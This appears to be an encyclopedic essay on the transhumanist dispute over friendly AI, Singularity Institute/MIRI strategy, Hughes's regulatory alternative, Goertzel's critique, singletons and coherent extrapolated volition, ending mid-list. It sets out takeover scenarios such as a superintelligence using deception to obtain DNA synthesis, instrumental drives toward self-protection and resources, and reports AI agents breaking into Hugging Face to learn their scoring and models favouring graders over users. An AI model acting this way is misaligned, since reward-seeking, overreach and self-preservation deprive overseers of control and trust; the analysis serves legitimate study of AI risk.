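# Superintelligence, friendly AI and the charge of authoritarian thinking in the transhumanist movement

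## The organisations and what divided them

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. It became an organised movement in California in the late 1980s and spread to Europe during the 1990s. The movement was never large, and its main membership body had about 5,000 members in 2007. From about 2000, transhumanists disagreed over whether to place their main hope in superintelligent AI. The Singularity Institute, a charity formed around the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to build an artificial mind that was far more capable than any person and designed to be benevolent. Writers at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank on the movement's left, objected that the plan resembled religious prophecy and could justify enlightened despotism.

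### Superintelligence, the Singularity and friendly AI

A superintelligence is a mind, usually imagined as a machine, that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits the statistician I. J. Good with the first clear statement, in 1965, of the classic argument that one could arrive suddenly. If a machine could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity, it could also design better machines than people can, since design is one such activity. Its successor could then design a better machine still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. His premises imply a series of better machines, but an explosion follows only if the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder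 to find.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, gave the movement the word "Singularity" for the predicted point at which machines smarter than people begin improving themselves rapidly and human-directed history ends. In 1993 he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Physicists use "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where they cannot predict how physical laws will work. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) explains that Vinge borrowed the word because he thought the world after such machines would be just as unpredictable.

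A Singularitarian expects the Singularity and thinks people should act to bring it about safely. Writers who share the label have expected different outcomes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best known of them, plotted exponential trends in computing and predicted that humans and machines would merge by 2050, with radically longer lives and solutions to hunger and climate change. Yudkowsky thought the result depended on how programmers designed the first superintelligence. Friendly AI is his term for a superintelligence designed so that its goals stay good for humanity.

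A person can be a transhumanist without accepting any of these claims about superintelligence. Bostrom pointed out that gene therapy, anti-ageing medicine and memory-improving drugs could transform human life even if superintelligence never came, and that some transhumanists doubted AI would ever bring very sudden change. The dispute over friendly AI was therefore also about the movement's purpose.

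### The Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association

Max O'Connor studied philosophy at Oxford and helped to pioneer cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them, in England. In 1988 he moved to the University of Southern California, where he and a fellow student, T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* and, in 1992, the Extropy Institute. They meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the physical drift towards disorder. O'Connor changed his name to Max More as a reminder always to improve.

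The Extropians were libertarians. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) traces their politics to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. They held that a market without a state creates free and dynamic order, and they saw government and egalitarianism as threats to each person's self-transformation. One of More's five founding principles was "spontaneous order". In 2000 he replaced it with "open society", which favoured the rule of law and opposed authoritarian control, and he denied that his philosophy was libertarian. But in a poll of the Extropian mailing list in early 2002, 56% of respondents still called themselves libertarian or anarchist.

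Many of the same people already looked forward to a Singularity. On average, respondents to the 2002 poll expected the next great upheaval in humanity's future to come in 2017. Some were unsentimental about who would survive it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the Extropian board, said it did not matter what people did, because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher later at Oxford, and David Pearce, a British utilitarian, wanted a broader organisation and founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Bostrom wrote that they meant it to serve transhumanists across the political spectrum and to make the subject academically respectable, without the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. Leading Extropians, including More, helped to draft its founding documents, but the result was less libertarian than anything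 the Extropians had published. The association's Declaration called for a social order able to carry out responsible decisions, and warned that a disaster or war involving advanced technology could cause the extinction of intelligent life. Its FAQ acknowledged that enhancement might widen inequality, and suggested that a society could then tax and redistribute, or pay for genetic enhancements through social security, rather than ban the technology.

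By 2002 the association had about 1,500 members and an elected board chaired by Bostrom. The Extropy Institute had joined it as an affiliate after what Hughes calls a tense initial reception.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky took part in the same discussions and posted his work to the Extropians' mailing list. He published "The Singularitarian Principles" on 1 January 2000. On 27 July that year he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided its first funding. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives these dates and reports that the institute's tax forms stated its purpose as creating a friendly, self-improving AI.

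In 2000 the Singularity Institute put less emphasis on making AI "friendly" than it did later. According to a January 2024 strategy update from MIRI, as the institute has called itself since 2013, its founders at first wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then concluded that he had been completely wrong. If a machine can be very good at reaching its goals whatever they are, its designers have to give it concern for human beings. MIRI says the institute turned to that problem around 2003. By the time the IEET's writers took up the argument, the institute feared the kind of machine it hoped to build and thought someone careful had to build it first.

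Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, ran its public side. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) listed three long-term goals, which were to research safe, self-improving AI, help the public understand what it would mean for society, and educate students who could establish it as a field. He argued that the work was urgent because people had "temporary but powerful leverage" over the outcome and only a small group of scientists understood the central issues.

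The master of ceremonies at that summit was Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal. In 2012 Hughes named Thiel as the institute's principal backer and emphasised his politics, which Hughes described as anarcho-capitalist, meaning a belief in markets without a state. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists the Thiel Foundation as a past donor that gave a total of $1,627,000. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that came later, has given $15.9 million, almost ten times as much, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has given $5.4 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also lists three anonymous Ethereum investors who gave at least half a million dollars each, one of them in 2026. Thiel's money is therefore relevant to the years of the original dispute, but hardly to the institute since.

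Thiel has also turned against Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he had funded. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports that in a September 2025 lecture, Thiel described the modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Greta is the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg.

### The IEET and the technoprogressives

James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, thought the movement needed a left wing, and he called what he wanted democratic transhumanism. *Democratic transhumanism* (Hughes, 2005) dates the label to 2002. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, he argued that people should control their own bodies, that governments should test enhancement technologies for safety, and that everyone should have access to them, if necessary through universal health care. Bostrom saw this larger role for government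 as the key difference between Hughes's position and More's. Hughes and his allies later preferred the word "technoprogressive", meaning a left-leaning supporter of enhancement technology who wants it publicly regulated and available to all.

Hughes and Bostrom founded the IEET as a home for such thinkers, with Hughes as executive director. Hughes dates the founding to 2005 and Bostrom to 2004. Bostrom's date is safer because he published it in April 2005, soon after the event.

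At first the technoprogressives argued with libertarians and Singularitarians about research funding, safety rules and fair access. As more transhumanists came to worry about catastrophe, Hughes recalled, the argument widened to whether public policy could reduce such risks at all. Libertarians relied on individuals and markets to keep up with technology, while technoprogressives wanted elected governments to steer it. Many Singularitarians thought that governments were too slow to matter and that, in Hughes's summary, only small groups of computer scientists writing a "friendliness code" could decide between catastrophe and paradise. Hughes was describing his opponents more sharply than they would have described themselves, but Emerson's talk of a small group with temporary leverage suggests that Hughes did not invent the idea.

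### Shared people and changing names

The groups overlapped, and the critics in this dispute knew the people they criticised and argued with them in public. Bostrom co-founded both the World Transhumanist Association and the IEET, and also wrote about superintelligence and human extinction, which the Singularity Institute regarded as its own subjects. In September 2007 the institute invited Hughes to speak at its second Singularity Summit, along with two other writers connected with the IEET, the futurist Jamais Cascio and the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put the audience at about 600. Hughes gave a talk titled "Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?", Yudkowsky gave one titled "The Challenge of Friendly AI", and the two then sat on the same panel.

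The names changed often enough to confuse a reader of the older texts:

- 1998: Bostrom and Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association.
- 2000: Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
- 2004 or 2005: Bostrom and Hughes found the IEET, which has kept its name.
- 2009: The World Transhumanist Association becomes Humanity+, in the same year as a contest for its board between the left and an alliance of libertarians and Singularitarians. The Extropy Institute's supporters had by then largely moved into it. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis launch Singularity University, a separate venture that teaches entrepreneurs.
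- December 2012 and January 2013: Singularity University buys the Singularity Summit. To avoid confusion between the two bodies, the Singularity Institute agrees to give up its name and becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as MIRI (2013) announced.
- 2023: MIRI puts policy and public communication ahead of its own research, and seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.
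- 2026: MIRI describes stopping AI development altogether, until someone has solved the problem of controlling its goals, as "the only reasonable response".

### Three questions in dispute

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, proposed a worldwide ban on research into the most dangerous technologies. The Singularity Institute wanted to build a safe superintelligence before anyone built an unsafe one, while Hughes wanted regulation and international security policy. Whether friendly AI was the right response depends on how quickly a superintelligence could appear, whether governments could stop it, and whether anyone knows how to make one friendly. The institute, later renamed MIRI, changed its position on this.

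People also disagreed about whether belief in friendly AI works like a religion. Hughes compared the Singularity to the Christian Rapture, in which God takes the faithful to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. He conceded that most Singularitarians angrily rejected such comparisons, saying that they were extrapolating from evidence. The belief could resemble a religion in its content, in the hopes that make it attractive, or in how the group treats doubters, and evidence of one resemblance is not evidence of the others.

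The most serious charge was that the project favours rule without consent. A machine far more capable than all of humanity could impose whatever goals its designers gave it, and nobody elects the designers. Yudkowsky replied that the machine should work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought better, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Hughes objected to anyone, human or machine, who claims to know people's interests better than they do and acts on that claim without being accountable to anyone.

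## Friendly AI or public regulation: two answers to the same danger

Hughes (2007), in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, told the audience at the Singularity Summit that he agreed with most Singularitarians that machines with general intelligence were likely and dangerous. He thought that "self-willed" machine minds greater than human ones would very probably appear within fifty years. They might magnify the malice or stupidity of the people who controlled them, or develop aims that conflicted with human aims. He disagreed with his hosts at the Singularity Institute about what to do.

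### Why the institute put friendliness first

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features a benevolent machine would need. He later made the strategic case for building one in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008).

Yudkowsky's argument starts with speed. A person can learn, and natural selection can improve a species, but neither redesigns the process that does the improving. An AI able to rewrite its own code could become better at rewriting code. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Whether a chain reaction grows or dies away depends on whether k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another, is above or below 1. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its radiation doubled every two minutes. The team could control it only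 because a few of the neutrons came seconds late. If the reaction had not depended on them, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.

If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to k more, one improvement starts a series of 1 + k + k² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. At k = 0.9994, progress stops after about 1,667 improvements. At k = 1.0006, the total grows without limit. Fermi's workers added uranium and graphite to the first nuclear reactor at a steady rate until its chain reaction became self-sustaining, and steady AI research likewise does not guarantee steady results.

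The comparison shows how a sudden jump could happen, but not whether one will. Fermi could calculate that the pile would reach k = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. Nobody had a similar calculation for AI, and AI's k might fall as the easy improvements ran out. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had no precise theory, but he thought sharp jumps were likely and that planning for them was the cautious choice.

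Yudkowsky argued that greater intelligence would not make a machine kind. Many biologists before the 1960s had expected natural selection to produce pleasant results and invented reasons why it would. He warned against reasoning the same way about AI. A machine could destroy people without hating them, because "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

Programmers could fail even with good intentions. They might choose the wrong goal, such as making an AI enforce communism, libertarianism or some other favourite system. The machine would then keep enforcing that system even after learning that it made people miserable. Or they might choose a good goal but fail to put it into the code. Yudkowsky's example was a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then to reward them for producing it. A weak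 machine could earn the reward only by pleasing people, but a very powerful one might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. The fault would therefore stay hidden until nobody could correct it. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had relied on an analogy with image recognition that did not apply to learning from rewards in general. In Hibbard's design, the machine would also learn what happiness is from people's expressions of agreement.

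Yudkowsky's last premise was that the first machine past some threshold might decide everything. It could wipe out humanity if it was unfriendly, or stop hostile rivals if it was friendly. He calculated that it was physically possible for a machine to think a million times faster than a brain, doing a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He imagined one that worked out how proteins fold, ordered custom DNA by email, and used payment or deception to get somebody to mix the vials. Within about a week it might have the beginnings of its own molecular factory. A three-day lead over the next machine could be decisive, so whoever built the first one would have to get its goals right on the first attempt.

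### How many people have to cooperate

In Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing risk into three kinds by how many people they depend on. The table lists each kind with the facts about AI that would make it necessary or sufficient.

| Strategy | Who must cooperate | What would have to be true of AI | Yudkowsky's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Everyone, because one small group can defeat it | One hostile AI can destroy humanity, and no AI can stop people building more | Unworkable |
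| Majoritarian | Most of a legislature, an electorate or the world's countries | The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of friendly AIs can contain the rest | Sometimes workable, given decades |
| Local | One group with enough talent, will and money | The first powerful AI decides the outcome, or one friendly AI and human institutions can hold off all hostile ones | Usually the most plausible |

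He thought laws could sometimes be useful. They could make researchers publish their safety methods and penalise those whose machines did harm. This might be enough if a single careless project could do only limited damage. But whether one project could cause a global catastrophe depended on the technology, and legislation could not change that. He also thought a local plan would be far easier to carry out, because raising $100 million, though hard, was much easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

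Yudkowsky doubted that governments could control AI by controlling supercomputers. States can watch for uranium enrichment plants, but computers were already in watches and dishwashers, and laptops would come to match earlier supercomputers. He thought only a lack of knowledge prevented people from building dangerous AI. He would not argue for restrictions on computing, but he would not put much effort into fighting them either. In his view, slowing a dangerous technology required a majority to act, and halting one tended to require everybody.

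He chose to prepare for the hardest case, in which the first AI must be friendly. He reasoned that a design that stays friendly through a sudden jump should also stay friendly through slow growth, and that people could switch to a majoritarian plan if no jump came. This reasoning is sound for designing a machine but weaker for politics. By his own account, a movement for majority action needs decades of work, so a group that waited to see how fast AI developed would start very late.

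### Hughes's public programme

Hughes wanted several safeguards at once, most of which did not depend on anyone working out how to make AI friendly. He asked designers to aim for software that could recognise and relate to human minds, perhaps with empathy, even if machines later outgrew human ways of thinking. He also wanted governments and security companies to develop detectors and countermeasures for self-willed software, building on the networks that already tracked computer viruses.

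Hughes was thinking of programs that evolve on the internet as well as designed ones. Such a program would not have to be clever to cause trouble, any more than rats or cockroaches do. His example was the Storm worm, which had taken over as many as two million computers. When researchers tried to examine it, the infected machines flooded them with traffic to knock them offline. Hughes had looked for computer security experts who were planning for more intelligent threats and found hardly any. He suggested working through existing agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, in which about 40 countries restricted trade in weapons and in civilian technology with military uses, including supercomputers. But he thought an international police force for AI would probably need AI itself, and that its officers might control it about as well as a soldier controls an elephant on a battlefield.

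Hughes urged people to enhance their own intelligence too, so that they could compete with machines in the economy and in any conflict. He argued that people at least know what human minds are like, and that some human minds are already friendly. Yudkowsky agreed in his 2008 chapter that more intelligent people would find friendly AI easier to build. But he doubted that enhancement was safer or easier than friendly AI, or that anyone could choose which came first. He has been right about the order so far, because AI has advanced much faster than any technology for raising human intelligence.

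Hughes thought machines would probably replace most human occupations by the middle of the century, so he proposed a social wage, an income for everyone funded by what robots produce. He cited one forecast of 50% unemployment by 2050 and another of 60% by 2030, though he doubted the second. The 2030 forecast now looks very unlikely, since HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) gives US unemployment as 4.0%. The case for sharing the gains does not depend on that date, though a later one would make it less urgent.

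The last part of the programme covered the legal position of machine minds. Machines able to understand and obey the duties of a democratic society should have rights, including the rights to own property and vote. A mind that wanted powers as dangerous as a car or a gun would need a licence. Only accountable democratic government could hold powers comparable to a bomb, and Hughes was willing to discuss banning some technology. He also asked whether it was right to make a sentient machine always put human interests before its own. The institute's strategic argument did not address this problem for friendly AI, which arises because a mind can be safe for people and still have a complaint about how they made it.

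Bailey, who reported on the summit for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objected to leaving the most powerful AIs to governments. He argued that governments could themselves behave like "not-so-smart superhuman psychopaths", and that nobody could permanently stop dangerous people from building AI in secret. He concluded that everyone should hope the Singularity Institute built a friendly AI first. His first objection applies to any powerful owner, including a small private institute. His second depends on whether people can build advanced AI cheaply enough to hide it, as did Yudkowsky's doubts about regulation.

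### Alien minds and changing motives

Hughes called the friendly AI work "a good project", but expected it mainly to teach us how to make friendly human beings. He thought people with vast power also had to be accountable. He objected to the hope that a few programmers in a laboratory would solve the world's problems, and saw that hope as a bias produced by religious expectation.

His family had kept a gecko for ten years, and he had never felt any communication with it, though by his figure they shared 60% of their DNA. To the gecko, he might as well have been a tree that moved. An AI would have no evolutionary history in common with us, and it might experience time at a completely different speed. If it looked for intelligent life on Earth, it might try to talk to the New York Stock Exchange or the bacteria in our gut.

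The gecko example is good evidence that one mind can fail to understand another, but weaker evidence that it cannot know the other's goals. A keeper who cannot communicate with a gecko can still know that it wants to eat insects. Yudkowsky also expected AI to be alien, and for that reason thought designers should specify its motives instead of trusting it to share ours. The example is a bigger problem for Hughes's own proposal of empathy, because it is hard to test whether a mind feels empathy if nobody can understand it.

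Hughes also argued that a machine's motives could drift, or that someone could edit them. He showed a cartoon in which a robot swears on Wikipedia's entry for "Honor" not to kill anyone, then goes to edit the entry. He said that people already learn to override some of their moral intuitions, and that computers would be able to do the same.

Yudkowsky often met this objection and answered it in his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic. He argued that being able to change your goals does not give you a reason to change them. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die. To prevent accidental changes, he suggested mathematical proof. Engineers already used computer-checked proofs to verify chips with 155 million transistors, and an AI might check each change to its own code in the same way. The pill argument is a good answer to deliberate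 editing by a machine that already has good goals. The proofs were only a suggestion, since nobody knew how to write down what they should prove. Neither answer helps if another person changes the code, so Hughes's licences and security measures would still matter in that case.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel knew the institute well. It had helped to fund his open-source project OpenCog in 2008 and had given him the title of director of research. He was still an adviser when he criticised its main argument. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, gave that name to the belief that anyone who builds advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He could not find the argument written out anywhere, so he reconstructed it from conversations and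 online posts as four claims:

- A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people. Goertzel found this fairly plausible, but thought that wide intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values would soon stop respecting them. He replied that human values have changed throughout history, already take many forms, and seem robust.
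- A "hard takeoff", in which an AGI improves itself rapidly and massively, is fairly likely, and people could not stop it. He thought it possible, but only after a machine had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected the approach to that level to be gradual.
- A hard takeoff would very probably produce a machine with no respect for people's right to exist, unless it began from a provably friendly design. He thought nobody could estimate this probability before experimenting with early AGIs.

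He accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises and that AGI could in the worst case kill everyone, but he denied that anyone had shown this outcome to be likely. His statement of the second claim leaves out a stronger version, that roughly human values are very difficult to put into a machine in the first place.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about an abstract computer applies to a real one only if our physics is right, and nobody can define "safe" precisely enough for a proof. He suspected that any general intelligence with limited computing power has to be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

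As an alternative, Goertzel proposed building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and studying their ethics as well as their abilities. Humanity could then decide together whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. Delay could mean more deaths, however, since advanced AI might cure diseases that kill people every day. Goertzel also acknowledged the plan's obvious weakness, which is that the experiment itself would cause a catastrophe if one of the early machines could rapidly make itself far more intelligent. The IEET carried the essay on its website.

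The economist Robin Hanson, in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, disagreed with both sides. He doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month, and thought it even less likely that a small, secretive team could make such a machine safe. But he did expect machine intelligence to speed up economic growth suddenly, and he expected competition to produce minds with values we would dislike. He thought this acceptable if not ideal, because our own values differ from our ancestors'. He considered a world government set up to prevent it a greater risk.

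Some readers who sympathised with the institute also wanted it to put its argument in writing. A contributor to Less Wrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, made a list called *What I would like the SIAI to publish*. Its topics included the likelihood of gradual development, the downsides of slowing research, and the disagreement of most AI scientists.

The institute's new director, Luke Muehlhauser, conceded the point. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel complained that staff kept telling him how unlikely a random mind was to be friendly, although nobody was proposing to build one. Goertzel himself proposed to give a machine friendly-looking goals and raise it in human society. He said that when he pressed staff on this, they retreated to saying that the risk was above zero and that care was sensible. Muehlhauser replied that the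 Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. Coming from the institute's own director, this is strong evidence about how the institute had presented its case, though it doesn't make the idea false.

Muehlhauser had a better argument than the one about random minds. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro held that almost any advanced AI would want to protect itself, gain resources and improve itself, since these help with nearly every goal. A machine could therefore come into conflict with people even if its makers chose its goals carefully. Goertzel thought the argument worked only where many separate AIs competed for resources. Muehlhauser answered in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) that the argument had never depended on that condition, and referred Goertzel to a version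 by Bostrom. He was right about the logic, because a single machine also needs energy and materials, though how far it would go to get them depends on its goals.

Goertzel kept looking for a middle way. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012), published in the IEET's journal, argued that developers probably could not guarantee friendliness but could make it more likely without halting their research. Critics outside the movement thought that even the goal was confused. *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, described a robot babysitter whose charge asks for ice cream. To be sure of doing the right thing, the robot would have to settle questions of nutrition, psychology and parental authority. On this view, people would have to solve ethics before they could guarantee that a machine would behave ethically.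 This is a serious objection to guarantees, but a machine can make minor ethical mistakes without endangering humanity.

### The premises in 2026

AI is improving quickly and now helps with its own development, but there is no clear evidence of a runaway process. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), the evaluator METR measures the length of the software tasks that models complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. That length has risen from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours, and it doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A month later, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment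 for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Goertzel's gradual approach describes events better so far, though Yudkowsky could reply that the Chicago nuclear reactor was also built layer by layer until it went critical.

His claim that intelligence does not bring good behaviour has much better support. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mostly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Højmark and colleagues, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), took versions of one OpenAI model from successive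 stages of training and taught them that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. This resembles the fault that Yudkowsky saw in Hibbard's proposal, where the machine learns to seek the reward instead of what the reward stood for. Goertzel's best reply is less reassuring than it was in 2010, because none of these systems was a random mind. Neither finding shows that such a system would kill everyone, and both came from studying early systems, as Goertzel had recommended. The break-in also makes Hughes's request for detectors and countermeasures look practical.

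Nobody has tested the idea that the first superintelligence decides everything. Yudkowsky's simplest version assumed that AI projects would be few and far apart. That no longer holds, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together and Chinese developers are some months behind them. His versions in which the first project leads by hours or days remain possible.

The premise that only missing knowledge separates people from dangerous AI has aged worst. Leading developers now need enormous numbers of specialised chips. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) that the chipmaker's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. Governments can find large data centres much more easily than a clever program on a laptop. Regulation is therefore more practical than Yudkowsky expected, at least while the most capable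 models need this much hardware.

### MIRI's turn to governments and the public

The institute, by then called MIRI, abandoned the local strategy for a different reason. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI wrote that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend) in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. It credited the release of ChatGPT, among other events, with making policymakers more willing to discuss extinction.

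MIRI's new aim, Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended such research. In November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances but leave people free to use current, safe AI. The MIRI Technical Governance Team based the draft on limits on the computation used in training and restrictions on certain research.

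MIRI now campaigns publicly, much like other pressure groups. Its *Announcing* (2026) lists interviews, a fireside chat at Yale that replaced a debate on banning superintelligence, graphics for supporters to share, and six new governance papers. In October 2026 MIRI updated a memo of Chinese statements supporting international AI governance, presumably to answer the common objection that China would never agree.

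In 2008 Yudkowsky classed a halt to AI development among the plans that tend to need everyone's cooperation, and he doubted that controls on computing would work. The draft treaty has a better chance than his old categories imply, because modern training is so expensive that only a few countries and companies can defeat the treaty today. But he also warned that better hardware lets people build AI with less understanding, and limits on training alone would not remove that danger.

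MIRI has moved towards the treaties and public institutions that Hughes favoured, but has kept most of its old premises. Hughes was prepared to let democratic governments own the most powerful machines, but MIRI (2026) considers catastrophe the most likely result if anyone, including a government, builds superhuman AI with present methods.

The idea that a careful developer should build superintelligence first is now central to a dispute about Anthropic. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Center's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The Singularity Institute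 had faced a milder form of this problem. In 2010 it also hoped for a safe superintelligence, but Goertzel noted that its researchers were not trying to build practical AGI.

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Yudkowsky's 2008 scheme implies that the effect would be small, since he thought that slowing a technology required action by a majority.

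## The singleton and coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's preferred strategy depended on one friendly superintelligence becoming strong enough to hold off every hostile rival. Bostrom called a world with such a power at the top a "singleton", a term that also covers many arrangements that involve no machine. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was Yudkowsky's proposal for what the machine should do with its power, and he meant it to stop the machine's builders from imposing their own values. Critics have nonetheless read both ideas as plans for rule by machines.

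### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers would include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

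A singleton could be a world government, a superintelligent machine, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced. Bostrom also counted a moral code, if its followers treated each other better than they treated outsiders and so gave everyone a reason to join. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic. Today's dictators do not run singletons, because other states can threaten them. A company with a monopoly is even further from being a singleton, and would become one only if states could no longer tax it, regulate it or break it up.

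Bostrom stressed that a singleton could contain many different people and groups pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life and do little more than guarantee security.

His definition does not mention consent. An agency able to defeat every internal threat could defeat a justified revolt as well as a coup. In a democratic singleton, the voters might be the highest authority and could then change its policies or dissolve it. Under a machine or a dictator, people would have to rely on the ruler's continued goodwill.

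### Why Bostrom thought one might help

Bostrom thought singletons could be good, bad or neutral. He favoured a good one mainly because it could solve coordination problems, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and everyone ends up worse off. For example, two rival states might both be safer and richer with fewer weapons, but both keep arming because either would be in danger if it disarmed alone. A treaty helps only if they can check on each other and punish cheating, whereas an agency strong enough to disarm both could end the race. Bostrom was especially worried about future weapons that could cause extinction, and he noted that arms races are costly even without war.

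Bostrom also worried about other kinds of competition. He cited a model by Robin Hanson in which rival groups use up the resources of space as they race to colonise it. A state or small elite that got superintelligence first might harm everyone else or take most of the world's wealth. The winner could then become a singleton itself, but Bostrom thought a singleton set up beforehand might share the benefits more fairly. He also saw no firm reason to expect evolution to favour the traits people value. A singleton could change which traits helped their bearers multiply.

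The main danger is that a bad singleton ruins a whole civilisation. When a single state goes bad, its people can emigrate, rivals can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can copy better societies elsewhere. Nobody under a bad singleton would have these remedies. Bostrom thought surveillance and mind control might make such a singleton permanent, and he returned to surveillance in later work. He also warned that trying to create a singleton by force could be costly and risky.

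Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He cited the growth of human organisation from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. This is fairly weak evidence for the final step to a singleton, since large states can resist a merger more effectively than small bands could. Bostrom also noted that cryptography might make central control harder.

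### What CEV extrapolates, and from whom

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating Fred's volition means starting from a model of his mind and working out what he would want under better conditions.

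Yudkowsky proposed that a friendly superintelligence should do this for all of the roughly six billion people then alive. It would have to model their emotions and moral arguments as well as their practical aims. He named four conditions:

- **They knew more.** Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
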